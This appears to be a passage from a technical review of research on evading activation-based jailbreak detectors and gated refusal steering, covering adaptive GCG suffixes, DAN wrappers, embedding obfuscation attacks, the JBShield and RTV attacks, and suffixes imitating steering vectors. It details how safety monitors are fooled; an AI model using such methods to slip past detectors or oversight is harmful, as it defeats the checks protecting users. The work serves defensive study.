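An attacker can use an optimizer to look for that padding directly. Bosco and Srinivasan searched for a suffix that minimized the detector's average score on one set of harmful prompts, then appended it to prompts that the search hadn't used. The search swapped tokens one position at a time and kept the best candidate, much like GCG, but it used no gradients. It tried 9,600 candidates (150 rounds of 64), compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments.

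This small search was enough to disable the gate. The detector fired on every harmful prompt without the suffix and on none with it. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%, the same rate as with no defense.

The suffix only had to evade the detector. Falcon-Mamba complies with about 10% of plain harmful requests, so a 95% success rate without the defense implies that these prompts already contained a working jailbreak. An attacker can therefore take a published jailbreak that works on the model and add a suffix that keeps the gate from firing, without optimizing for both at once. This works as long as the suffix doesn't interfere with the jailbreak, and here it apparently didn't.

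With the threshold moved to a 1% false positive rate, the same detector also caught this attack, firing on every attacked prompt. The suffix had lowered the median score from 7.8 to −7.7, which is below zero but still far above the scores of benign prompts. The search minimized the score without targeting a particular threshold, so the comparison is fair for a suffix found with this budget. A longer suffix or a gradient-based search might have lowered the score further.

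### Why appended text can't hide the request

Changing how the detector combines its token scores gives a stronger fix. Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the plain average with a harm-weighted pool:

score = Σₜ wₜ·sₜ, where wₜ = exp(τ·sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(τ·sᵤ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. Tokens with higher harm scores get larger weights, and τ controls how sharply the weights favor the highest scores. Consider a prompt with 10 request tokens that each score 8 and 90 padding tokens that each score −10. The padding dominates the plain average, which is −8.2. With τ = 1, each request token has about 66 million times the weight of a padding token, and the pooled score is 8.0.

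A simpler option is to use only the highest token score. According to Bosco and Srinivasan, the probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this so that a long benign context can't mask a short harmful passage.

The harm-weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 appended sentences, against a threshold of 6. The suffix that had kept the averaging detector from firing moved the median score only from 46.0 to 45.7. Bosco and Srinivasan then ran 200 rounds of search directly against the harm-weighted pool. It still fired on every attacked prompt, and the score didn't fall.

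These results arise because appended tokens can't change the activations of earlier tokens in a causal language model. The scores of the request tokens are therefore fixed before the suffix begins, and the suffix can only add new scores to the pool. With maximum pooling, this can't lower the pooled score, because adding numbers to a list never reduces its maximum. With the harm-weighted pool, a large number of moderately high scores could still lower the pooled score, but only slightly. A bigger search wouldn't help the attacker in either case.

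These pools are prone to false alarms on long texts, because a single token with an unusually high score can trigger the gate and longer texts contain more tokens. If each token of a benign text had an independent 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token prompt would trigger the gate about 1% of the time and a 10,000-token document 63% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, but the problem remains. A defender therefore has to set the threshold using benign texts as long as the ones users send. Bosco and Srinivasan found that switching pools didn't change over-refusal, but they measured it on short prompts.

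### Text placed before the request

The causal guarantee covers only text that comes after the request. The activations of every request token can depend on text placed before the request, so an attacker can use a prefix to change the scores that a suffix does not affect.

Many handwritten jailbreaks already put most of their text before the harmful request. A well-known example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. Bosco and Srinivasan tested it on RWKV-6, a recurrent model that, like Falcon-Mamba, has no attention. The detector fired on 100% of plain harmful prompts but on none of the same prompts when they were wrapped in DAN, and its average harm probability fell from 1.000 to 0.011. This was a static attack, since nobody had optimized the wrapper against this detector.

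The failure had a limited effect on harmful output, because RWKV-6 complied with only 19% of the wrapped requests even without steering. When Bosco and Srinivasan bypassed the detector and applied the refusal vector to every prompt, the rate fell by 11 percentage points to 8%. The failure could increase harmful output much more on a model that DAN jailbreaks more reliably.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that the wrapper changes how the model represents the request, rather than just exploiting a flaw in one detector. Their evidence is a second detector that they trained on Llama-3.1-8B and mapped into RWKV-6's activation space. Its average probability fell from 0.994 to 0.000 on the wrapped prompts. But if both detectors averaged over tokens in the same way, dilution could explain both failures, because a long persona description would outweigh a short request in each average. If the wrapper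 was longer than 128 tokens, the request may have been outside the window. A harm-weighted pool would help against dilution but not against a change in the request's own activations. Bosco and Srinivasan report no test of that pool on DAN prompts, so the cause is unresolved.

The result also depends on the jailbreak template, since a detector that catches one template can evidently miss another completely. In a separate check, the RWKV-6 detector fired on all 100 harmful prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan placed in a jailbreak template they don't name.

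Some detectors catch harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak template because they respond to the template rather than the request. Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors on plain prompts and then tested them on harmless requests inside a jailbreak template. The Falcon-Mamba detector flagged 78% of these requests, and the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B detectors flagged all of them. Such a detector does very well in a test that uses the same template, but an attacker can write a different one.

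Adding wrapped harmless prompts, labeled as benign, to the training data mostly solved this. False alarms fell to zero for all three models, and the detectors still caught every wrapped harmful prompt. But the fix failed at one of two locations in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, where the retrained detector still fired on every wrapped harmless prompt. This training makes a detector more likely to respond to the request itself, but these results don't show that it will recognize the request in a wrapper it hasn't encountered.

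An attacker can also rewrite the request by paraphrasing it, translating it or replacing its most incriminating words. This changes the tokens themselves, and the causal guarantee doesn't cover tokens that are no longer there. Bosco and Srinivasan say that their test leaves this case out. The attacker is limited by having to keep enough of the original meaning for the answer to be useful, but the detector must then recognize that meaning in unfamiliar words.

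Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from static attacks on other detectors. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Llama-2-7B, a detector called HiddenDetect scored 0.786 on GCG suffixes but only 0.432 on PAP, which rephrases requests as persuasive appeals. Another detector, HSF, scored 0.702 on GCG and 0.448 on requests translated into Zulu. But HiddenDetect scored 0.921 on the Zulu prompts, and a third detector, SaP, did better on both kinds of rewriting than on GCG. Rewriting therefore defeats some detectors without any optimization, and an attacker who can try several methods needs only one to work.

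### Adaptive GCG against published detectors

HiddenDetect, HSF and SaP did much worse when Zhang and colleagues optimized prompts against them. The researchers first set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 benign prompts. They then ran GCG with an extra evasion loss term written for each detector.

HiddenDetect is the closest of the three to CAST's gate. It takes the activation at the prompt's last token and measures its cosine similarity to a refusal vector r. The evasion loss adds up this similarity over the monitored layers:

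L_evasion = Σₗ cos(hₗ, r)

The attacker can lower the sum by shrinking the component along r, making that component negative, or enlarging everything perpendicular to r. Reversing the sign wouldn't work against CAST's score, which ignores the sign, but enlarging the perpendicular part lowers that score too.

HSF joins the final-layer activations of the last few tokens and feeds them to a small neural network, which outputs a harm probability. The evasion loss is −log(1 − probability), so it falls as the harm probability falls.

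SaP defines a safe region in activation space with many flat boundaries. If z is now the prompt's activation, each boundary j requires φⱼ·z ≤ ξⱼ, and SaP flags any prompt that violates at least one of these conditions. The evasion loss is the largest violation, or zero once the activation is inside the region:

L_evasion = max(0, maxⱼ(φⱼ·z − ξⱼ))

Zhang and colleagues point out that satisfying every condition still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. When there are fewer boundaries than dimensions, the activation can move in some directions without changing any of the values that SaP checks. CAST's gate has the same gap in the directions perpendicular to its one vector, although SaP uses many vectors.

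Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of attacks that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection by multiplying the two rates, which assumes that the outcomes are independent. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible values for this share, given the reported rates.

| Detector | Model | Jailbreak success | Attacks detected | Reported joint success | Possible range |
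|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Llama-2-7B | 81% | 4% | 78% | 77–81% |
| HSF | Llama-2-7B | 67% | 28% | 48% | 39–67% |
| SaP | Llama-2-7B | 62% | 0% | 62% | 62% |
| HiddenDetect | Vicuna-7B | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| HSF | Vicuna-7B | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| SaP | Vicuna-7B | 92% | 0% | 92% | 92% |

The independence assumption matters only for HSF on Llama-2-7B. In every other case, the detector caught so few attacks that nearly every jailbreak must have evaded detection. A fourth detector, GradSafe, which examines gradients instead of activations, was also easy to evade. It caught 12% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B, giving joint success rates of 50% and 81%, respectively.

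HiddenDetect caught 83% of ordinary GCG prompts and SaP caught 73%. Adding the evasion loss reduced these rates to 4% and 0%, respectively, on Llama-2-7B. HSF still caught 28% under the adaptive attack, but it was already a weak detector, catching only 38% of the ordinary prompts. The researchers chose the evasion weight that produced the most jailbreaks, not the most undetected ones, so a different weight might have evaded HSF more often.

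All of these thresholds were calibrated on benign prompts, and their target of flagging 5% of them was looser than the 1% that Bosco and Srinivasan used. Recalibration worked for the Falcon-Mamba detector because the suffix left attack scores far from the benign ones. GCG used gradients to move attack scores on HiddenDetect and SaP into the benign range. A defender has little room to lower the threshold further when attacks score the same as benign prompts. On Llama-2-7B, HiddenDetect already flagged 9% of the benign test prompts, above its 5% target, and still missed 96% of the attacks.

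The position of the tokens that the detectors read also favored the attacker. HiddenDetect reads the last token of the prompt and HSF reads the last few. These tokens come after the attacker's suffix or belong to it, so the suffix can change every activation the detectors use. A detector that pools scores over the whole prompt also includes the request's activations, which the suffix doesn't change. But the last token is useful because the model starts its answer from there, so the activation reflects what the model is about to do as well as what the user asked.

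HiddenDetect, HSF and SaP flag prompts without steering the model, but the results carry over to a gate that uses the same detector and threshold. Zhang and colleagues measured jailbreak success on the unsteered model, which is the model that answers when a gate doesn't fire. If HiddenDetect had been used to trigger a refusal vector on Vicuna-7B, it would have failed to apply the vector in essentially all of these attacks, and 90% of them would still have succeeded.

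## Whether harmful compliance must leave a readable trace

A defender could blame these failures on the particular detectors. HiddenDetect and HSF read only the end of the prompt, and a better detector might find signs of harm that they missed. But this assumes that there are always signs to find. The argument for that assumption goes like this:

1. To give a harmful answer, a model has to represent the harm in its activations.
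2. The activations that represent harm lie in a compact region, such as everything far enough along one direction.
3. A detector can learn the boundary of that region from examples.
4. So an attacker who moves the activations out of the region also loses the harmful answer.

If this is right, no prompt can keep a good gate from firing and still get a harmful answer.

Harmful compliance must leave a readable trace in a weak sense. The model computes each token of its answer from its last-layer activations, so if the text is recognizably harmful, those activations contain enough information to show it. A detector could always decode the text and have a capable judge read it, but that is an output filter. A gate like CAST's has to decide before the answer begins, so gated steering needs a trace that appears early and that a small detector can read.

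### What ordinary jailbreaks leave behind

Jailbreaks not tuned to evade a detector usually leave a trace. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that safety-relevant activations can persist even when an attack succeeds. Its detector uses the places in the model where activations on harmful and benign prompts overlap least.

Bailey and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether harmful compliance must leave a readable trace, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary chats from harmful requests with harmful answers, with no jailbreaks in the training data. The simplest probe scored an activation by its cosine similarity to a difference-of-means direction. The others included logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum, and a small MLP. Each probe had one version that used the last token of the prompt and another that used every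 token of the answer.

The researchers then collected jailbreaks that an automated grader had scored as drawing a harmful answer. The table shows how many of these each probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of benign examples. PAIR uses GPT-4 to rewrite a request until it works, AutoDAN evolves handwritten templates, and multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. The average also includes three other types of attack.

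| Probe | Tokens read | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | End of prompt | 16% | 0.4% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| Logistic regression | End of prompt | 92% | 64% | 100% | 76% | 84% |
| MLP | End of prompt | 96% | 83% | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Mean difference | Answer | 64% | 23% | 96% | 54% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Answer | 96% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
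| MLP | Answer | 97% | 97% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

The trained probes did well, especially on answers. The mean-difference probe applied to prompts did badly, missing nearly every PAIR and AutoDAN prompt, even though neither attack was designed to evade it. Of the probes, it is the most similar to a steering gate that compares the prompt with a single stored vector.

Sometimes a jailbreak leaves a clear trace that a detector scores the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3-8B with SAA, a published jailbreak that doesn't target the detectors. HSF, one of the detectors, had an AUROC of 0.002, so it scored almost every jailbreak as less harmful than almost every benign prompt. Reversing its score would have separated the two nearly perfectly on this attack, because the jailbreaks were distinct from benign prompts but lay outside the region HSF had learned to classify as harmful.

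Even typos can move activations away from the patterns a detector is built to recognize. David, Fomin and LeVi report in *Latent Undertow* that a typo or missing punctuation mark rotates a probe's readout direction by 43 to 56 degrees at the affected token, without really changing the model's response. The effect falls below 15% within about ten tokens, so it mostly matters for probes that read a single position.

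### Optimizing the trace away

An attacker can also try to remove the trace. An obfuscated activation is one that a detector scores as benign even though the model is doing what the detector should catch. Bailey and colleagues used the combined loss described earlier to find such activations.

Their main attack was an embedding attack, which appended a block of 16 vectors to the request where a 16-token suffix would go. Real tokens can only supply the vectors in the model's vocabulary, but the optimizer could set these vectors to any values. They trained one block against each detector, using many harmful requests at once, and tested it on requests not used in training. Each block was universal, meaning that it worked across requests.

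This attack, mentioned earlier, often cut the probes' recall (their true positive rate) from 100% to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers. It also worked on an outlier detector, which flags activations unlike those of benign text. The attackers could choose where the detector would fire. In one demonstration, they made its scores, plotted by layer and token, form a working QR code while the model gave a harmful answer.

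These results contradict the last step of the argument. The activations left the region each detector had learned, and the model still gave harmful answers. Either harm doesn't occupy one compact region, or the detectors learned the wrong boundary.

### Evasions that carry over to other detectors

Many of the suffixes also fooled detectors they weren't trained against. Suffixes trained against logistic regression got past MLP probes. Suffixes trained against probes that read the answer got past probes that read the prompt, but the reverse didn't hold. Suffixes trained against the outlier detector also fooled the prompt probes, but suffixes trained against probes didn't fool the outlier detector.

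The outlier detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of benign text, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For an activation h of dimension d, the score is

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / d

This is a squared distance from the average benign activation, measured relative to how much benign activations normally vary in each direction.

A two-dimensional example shows why the transfer might go only one way. Suppose benign activations cluster around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (6, 0). A probe flags any point whose first coordinate is above 3, and an outlier detector flags any point more than 3 units from the origin. An attacker who considers only the probe might move a harmful activation to (2, 10). The probe misses it, but the outlier detector flags it because it is 10.2 units from the origin. An attacker who considers only the outlier detector has to move the activation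 to within 3 units of the origin, for example to (1, 2), so the probe misses it too.

Bailey and colleagues offer this account as speculation, though it fits their results. If it is right, adding an outlier detector to a prompt probe stops attackers who prepared only for the probe, but an attacker who prepares for the outlier detector will often get past both.

### Seventy rounds of retraining

If there were only a few ways to hide harmful activations, a defender could find them all by retraining. To test this, Bailey and colleagues ran repeated rounds in which an attacker trained a new embedding suffix against the current detector, and a defender then retrained the detector on that suffix and all the earlier ones.

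They tried this with an MLP and with a growing collection of mean-difference probes. The collection gained a new direction dⱼ each round and scored an activation by its closest match:

score(h) = maxⱼ cos(h, dⱼ)

Both detectors learned to catch every previous suffix, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one that the latest detector missed. Jailbreaking rates stayed high against the MLP but were erratic against the collection of probes, averaging about 50%. The researchers attribute this to random failures of their optimizer, but it could also mean that the defender was making slow progress.

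The researchers can't rule out that a longer contest would end with a robust detector. Seventy directions are few in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the attacker still had many others to use. The researchers also retrained only detectors that read the prompt's last token, which the suffix can influence. They didn't test one that also scores the request's own tokens, which the suffix can't change.

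### Attacks made of real tokens

Embedding attacks feed vectors directly into the model, which a user typing into a chat window can't do. Bailey and colleagues had less success with real tokens. They searched for a separate suffix for each of 20 harmful requests, using the model's output probabilities and the detector's score but no gradients. The suffixes reduced detection for every probe, but they didn't fully evade the probes that read answers, and they jailbroke the model less often than the embedding attacks did. The researchers couldn't find a universal token suffix that evaded detection, and GCG didn't work for them at all. They think their search method succeeded where GCG failed because it could add and delete tokens as well as swap them.

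Later attacks suggest that part of the problem was the search. GCG did work for Zhang and colleagues, though on older models and with looser thresholds. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also had some success using a universal GCG suffix against a prompt-injection probe at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B. With a threshold that flagged 5% of benign inputs, the suffix cut the probe's recall from 100% to 47.5%. The same suffix reduced a separate text classifier's recall only from 62.5% to 60%, so the probe became the weaker detector. These detection rates don't show how many of the undetected injections still worked.

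*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) attacks JBShield, a defense that includes a form of conditional steering. JBShield scores a prompt's last token for a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its steering component adds the toxic vector when the toxic score is high and subtracts the jailbreak vector when the jailbreak score is high. JBShield's developers had reported that an adaptive version of GCG never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B.

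Because the rule required both scores to be high, the attacker could choose which one to suppress. Lowering only the jailbreak score was easy but never produced a harmful answer. Lowering only the toxic score worked on half of the 94 prompts for which the search found a suffix, or 47 of the original 100. The researchers' final attack also pushed the model away from refusing. They report a success rate of 53.4%, but that is out of 88 prompts, which is again 47 of the original 100. So adding the refusal term didn't increase the number of successful attacks. With the steering component on, the final attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 prompts.

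The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix the final attack produced, so a gate that fired on either score would have caught them all. But the search stopped once JBShield no longer flagged the prompt and the model didn't refuse. It didn't need to lower both scores, which an attack on that gate would have to do.

### The cost of hiding on a hard task

Bailey and colleagues also found evidence that favors the defender. In this experiment, the detectors looked for SQL, a database query language, instead of harm. The advantage of SQL is that a computer can run the model's code and check whether it returns the right data.

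The model was Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Two of the four detectors relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a dictionary of about 16,000 per layer. Ideally, a person can recognize what each feature means. One of these detectors used 30 hand-picked SQL features at each layer, and the second was a logistic regression on all the features. The remaining two detectors were ordinary probes on the activations.

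Embedding suffixes cut all four detectors' recall to near zero, and almost all the outputs still contained SQL. The result for the detector that used hand-picked features is hard to interpret because its recall depended heavily on the threshold. Without an attack, the paper reports that recall as both 0% and 91% at a 1% false positive rate, and as 100% at 2%. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts GCG to manipulate such features with real tokens, so embedding attacks aren't the only concern.

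But the SQL was often wrong. The researchers trained suffixes to evade detectors that read the first layer, the first two layers and so on, up to all 26. The more layers the detector read, the fewer of 210 database questions the model answered correctly. The trend held for every detector and was slightly stronger for those built on sparse autoencoders. In the 2026 version of the paper, Bailey and colleagues call this loss of accuracy an "obfuscation tax" and describe their overall results as nuanced.

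The loss may partly reflect a weak optimizer. Evading more layers is a harder search problem, and an optimizer that has trouble lowering the detector's score may also do worse at preserving correct SQL. The attack also used one suffix for all questions, and a suffix fitted to each question might do less damage. A larger model might also be able to evade the detector with less loss. But a separate experiment suggests that there is a limit to how far activations can change without affecting behavior. The researchers tried to make a model's activations as different from its normal ones as those of two unrelated prompts are from each other, while keeping its behavior the same. By the time the activations differed that much, the output was mostly incoherent.

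If a similar loss applies to harmful tasks, evading a detector would help an attacker less on the most difficult ones. Writing an insulting message takes little skill from the model, but in a long technical procedure small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 99% of the time, the whole procedure is correct 82% of the time. If evasion lowers the accuracy of each step to 95%, that figure drops to 36%.

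An attacker who can check the result, for example by running malicious code, can ask again until it works, but one who can't check it safely may have to trust an answer that is probably wrong. Nobody has shown that performance on SQL predicts whether harmful answers would work, and the usual jailbreak graders score answers on how specific and helpful they are, not on whether they would work.

How much steering benefits also depends on which tokens the gate reads. The SQL detectors read every token of the answer, so the attacker had to disguise the work while the model was doing it. If a gate reads only the prompt, the attacker can stop hiding once the answer begins, so the loss could be much smaller.

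### Detectors claimed to hold up

A detector that reads the answer is harder to fool, so a defender might monitor the answer instead. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a probe that reads the first five tokens of the answer and halts generation if it fires. The paper's detector-aware attack was very weak, as it only generated 21 variants of a prompt and kept the one with the lowest score. Even so, the probe on Llama caught only 65% of these attacks, and 30% succeeded. The probe on Mistral caught none.

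The same study tried a harmless preamble that pushed the harmful content past the five-token window. On Mistral, 52.5% of these attacks succeeded. The Llama probe halted all of them, but it also halted every benign answer in the test. Having the probe read the whole answer would close this gap, but the user may receive part of a harmful answer before the probe fires.

After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a detector called RTV. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. RTV lets plain harmful requests through because the model should refuse them by itself. At a 5% false positive rate, RTV caught all 164 suffixes made to beat JBShield. The best attack designed against RTV succeeded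 on 7% of prompts and took an average of 514 rounds of search, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield but close to the 500 rounds in the original GCG experiments.

Derya and Sunar explain this with a version of the argument that evasion destroys the behavior. They say that suppressing refusal moves a prompt away from the harmless pattern, so an attacker can't suppress refusal and match that pattern at the same time. Their own measurements make this doubtful, because at layer 18, which their attack targeted, successful jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppressing refusal had apparently moved them toward the harmless pattern.

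The attack on RTV may also have been flawed. Its evasion term, as printed, is

λ / (d² + ε)

where d is the distance from the harmless cluster, λ is a weight and ε is a tiny constant. Minimizing this term makes d larger, which would push the prompt away from the harmless cluster and make it easier to catch. The paper describes the term as doing the opposite, so this could be a misprint. But the smallest of the five weights the researchers tried worked best in their pilot, which is what one would expect if the term was hurting the attack. Until someone repeats the test with a corrected loss, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV is robust. An attacker may not need this kind of search anyway, since RTV caught only 58% of PAIR prompts.

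*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports even stronger resistance to an embedding attack. The attack altered the vectors of 20 harmful prompts over 100 steps, keeping them within a fixed distance of the originals. The detector caught all 20 prompts both before and after the attack. Their average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, about 1/600 of the drop needed to reach the threshold of zero. Either the detector is extremely stable or the attack hardly worked, and a test with more steps and a larger allowed change would help to tell which.

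Other evaluations use attackers closer to real users, who may learn only whether the system blocked them. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), an ordinary language model proposes inputs, gets feedback on which ones evaded the probe, and proposes more. The adaptive attackers in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) query the monitor or a stand-in for it and are rewarded for evading it. Both are reasonable tests of a hosted service, but a detector that passes them could still fail against gradient attacks.

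### What kind of detector the evidence rules out

There is good evidence that no single direction marks all harmful compliance. Bailey and colleagues' collection of probes kept failing even after it had stored more than 70 directions, and a single mean-difference direction missed most ordinary PAIR prompts. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction largely controls refusal, because adding a vector can make a model refuse even if that vector is a poor test of whether a prompt is harmful.

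Seventy rounds against two small detectors, both reading one token, can't establish that every finite detector must fail. A detector that decodes the answer and passes it to a judge is also finite, and it would catch whatever the judge could recognize.

A detector can run with little extra compute, but whether such a detector could be good enough is still an open question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself takes roughly 54 billion, so even 70 such probes would add only about 0.05%. In that study, probes were about as robust as classifiers that use much more compute, but only on static jailbreaks.

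False alarms are a more serious problem. If each of 70 probes flagged a different 0.1% of benign prompts, together they would flag 7%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.014%. The defender would have to raise every probe's threshold, which would make each one easier to evade.

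## Whether an optimized prompt can overpower a fixed added vector

An attacker who can't keep the gate from firing has to get a harmful answer out of the steered model. With always-on steering, this is the only option. The prompt has to shift the activations away from refusal by more than the vector shifts them toward it.

### The attacker's margin

In a simplified one-dimensional example, adding a fixed vector increases how far the attacker must shift the model's activation. Suppose a language model refuses whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 3. A plain harmful request has a component of 4, so the model refuses it. A jailbreak lowers the component to 1, and the model answers. The defender then adds a vector that raises the component by 4 on every prompt. The jailbroken prompt ends up at 5, and the model refuses again. To get an answer, the attacker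 has to lower the component to −1 or lower before the vector is added.

If a request starts at c, the refusal threshold is T and the steering strength is α, the attacker has to lower the component by more than

c − T + α

That is 1 without steering and 5 with it, so each unit of steering strength costs the attacker one more unit.

| Prompt | Component | Without steering | After adding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
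| Plain harmful request | 4 | refused | 8, refused |
| Jailbroken request | 1 | answered | 5, refused |
| Typical harmless request | 0 | answered | 4, refused |
| Request pushed far from refusal | −2 | answered | 2, answered |

When the added vector pushes even harmless requests past the refusal threshold, an attacker who makes a harmful request look exactly like a harmless one will still get a refusal. The request has to look more harmless than ordinary harmless requests do. This makes always-on steering hard to beat, but also impractical, because the model refuses harmless requests too. If a gate applies the vector only to requests that look harmful, the attacker only has to make the request look harmless.

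This model omits a lot. Prompts consist of real tokens, and there may be no prompt that takes the component below −1 while still asking for the harmful thing. Transformers rescale activations, so a fixed vector has less effect when the rest of the activation has a larger norm. Later layers can cancel the vector or respond to it in unexpected ways. If refusal depends on several directions, a defense that pushes along only one can still be attacked along the others. Some prompts may also get a harmful answer without lowering the refusal component.

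The best quantitative support for the idea that prompts and vectors trade off comes from an experiment on personas, not refusal. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They first showed it up to 128 examples of answers that fit the persona, and they steered it toward or away from the persona with a vector. The log-odds of an answer that fit the persona closely followed

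log-odds = b + a·α + γ·Nᵏ

Here N is the number of examples, α is the steering strength (negative if the vector opposes the persona), and the other letters are fitted constants, with k below 1. The effects of the prompt and the vector add up, as they do in the one-dimensional model. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model switches to the persona:

N* = (−(b + a·α) / γ)^(1/k)

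If k were 0.5, the attacker would need four times as many examples to overcome an opposing vector that doubled the numerator. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

If refusal worked this way, jailbreaking a model with a fixed vector would take a longer prompt but would still be possible, as long as the prompt fit in the model's context window. This is a big extrapolation, because the formula only holds for moderate steering strengths, and answering yes or no in character is very different from writing out a harmful procedure.

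### Prompts that lower the refusal component

Prompts can move activations away from refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat, then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions alone, with that suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless instructions.

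That result came from one suffix on one small model in 2024. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) extended the comparison to four kinds of attack, measuring at each layer how closely the average shift they caused aligned with the reverse of the refusal direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined suffixes token by token and found that a few tokens cause much of the effect. The more a token suppressed the model's refusal features, the less effect there was from also suppressing the model's harm features. This suggests that the two interventions partly do the same thing.

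Some newer attacks explicitly optimize against the refusal direction. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) searches for suffixes that bypass it. Derya and Sunar tried Directional-GCG, a version of GCG that has no target response and only tries to reduce the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. (They print the loss with a minus sign that would increase the similarity, but their description is clear.) Without a target response, the search has more freedom because the model can begin its answer in any way that isn't a refusal.

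None of these results shows that a prompt can overpower an added vector. In the one-dimensional example, they correspond to moving a request from 4 to about 0, where the steered model would still refuse it. As with CAST's score, a suffix can lower the cosine similarity without reducing the refusal component.

### Suffixes that imitate a steering vector

If a suffix could reproduce the effect of any steering vector, an attacker could reproduce the reverse of the defender's vector and cancel it. However, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions about how a model is initialized and trained, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering is zero. A model has a finite number of possible prompts, so their activations are a finite set of points in a continuous space, and adding a vector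 to one of these points almost never produces another.

Even if no prompt can reproduce steered activations exactly, this doesn't protect the defender much, because an attacker only needs to get close. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a whole number of millionths, but it is always within half a millionth of one. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can get to steered activations.

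Their experiments also show that a prompt can defeat refusal without imitating the vector's overall effect on activations. They compared the activations of Llama-3.2-1B steered away from refusal with those of the unsteered model prompted with examples of harmful requests being answered. With 32 to 64 examples, the unsteered model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered model's than they had been with no examples. This distance is measured across all directions, so the examples may still have lowered the refusal component while changing much else.

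Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, tested how well a suffix can approximate a vector. Akar's method, ActGCG, keeps GCG's token search but changes the loss. It first adds the vector to the model at four layers and records the activations at the formatting tokens between the user's request and the answer. Then it looks for a 20-token suffix that produces the same activations without the vector:

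L = Σ ‖activation with suffix − activation with vector‖²

The sum runs over the four layers and the formatting tokens. Each search took 250 steps.

This worked very well for a vector that makes the model answer in German. When each prompt had its own suffix, four small models answered in German 86.7% to 100% of the time. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 86.7% with the suffixes, 90% with the vector itself, and only 36.7% with ordinary GCG using a German opening as its target.

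The vector that steers away from refusal was harder to imitate. The table shows results on 22 harmful requests, scored separately by whether the answer avoids stock refusal phrases and by whether HarmBench's classifier, which is stricter, labels it a successful jailbreak.

| Model | Method | Avoids refusal phrases | Jailbreak by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Vector itself | 81.8% | 50.0% |
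| Gemma-2-2B | Suffix imitating the vector | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary GCG | 36.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Suffix imitating the vector | 90.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary GCG | 100% | 50.0% |

The suffixes stopped the models from sounding like they were refusing, but usually didn't produce a jailbreak. Part of the problem was the vector, which itself succeeded only half the time. Extending the search to 500 steps helped a bit, raising the HarmBench rates to 31.8% on Gemma and 54.5% on Qwen.

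Akar's suffixes replace a vector on an undefended model and don't have to counteract one, but the results give some idea of how far tokens can move an activation. For refusal, the suffixes matched their targets well at a strength of 1, which adds the full difference between the harmful and harmless averages at each of the four layers, but the match got worse above that. If a defender added the same vector at strength 1, an attacker would have to cancel it and then move the activations about as far again. The total is roughly a strength of 2, where the match had already worsened. This estimate is crude, and a longer search might change it.

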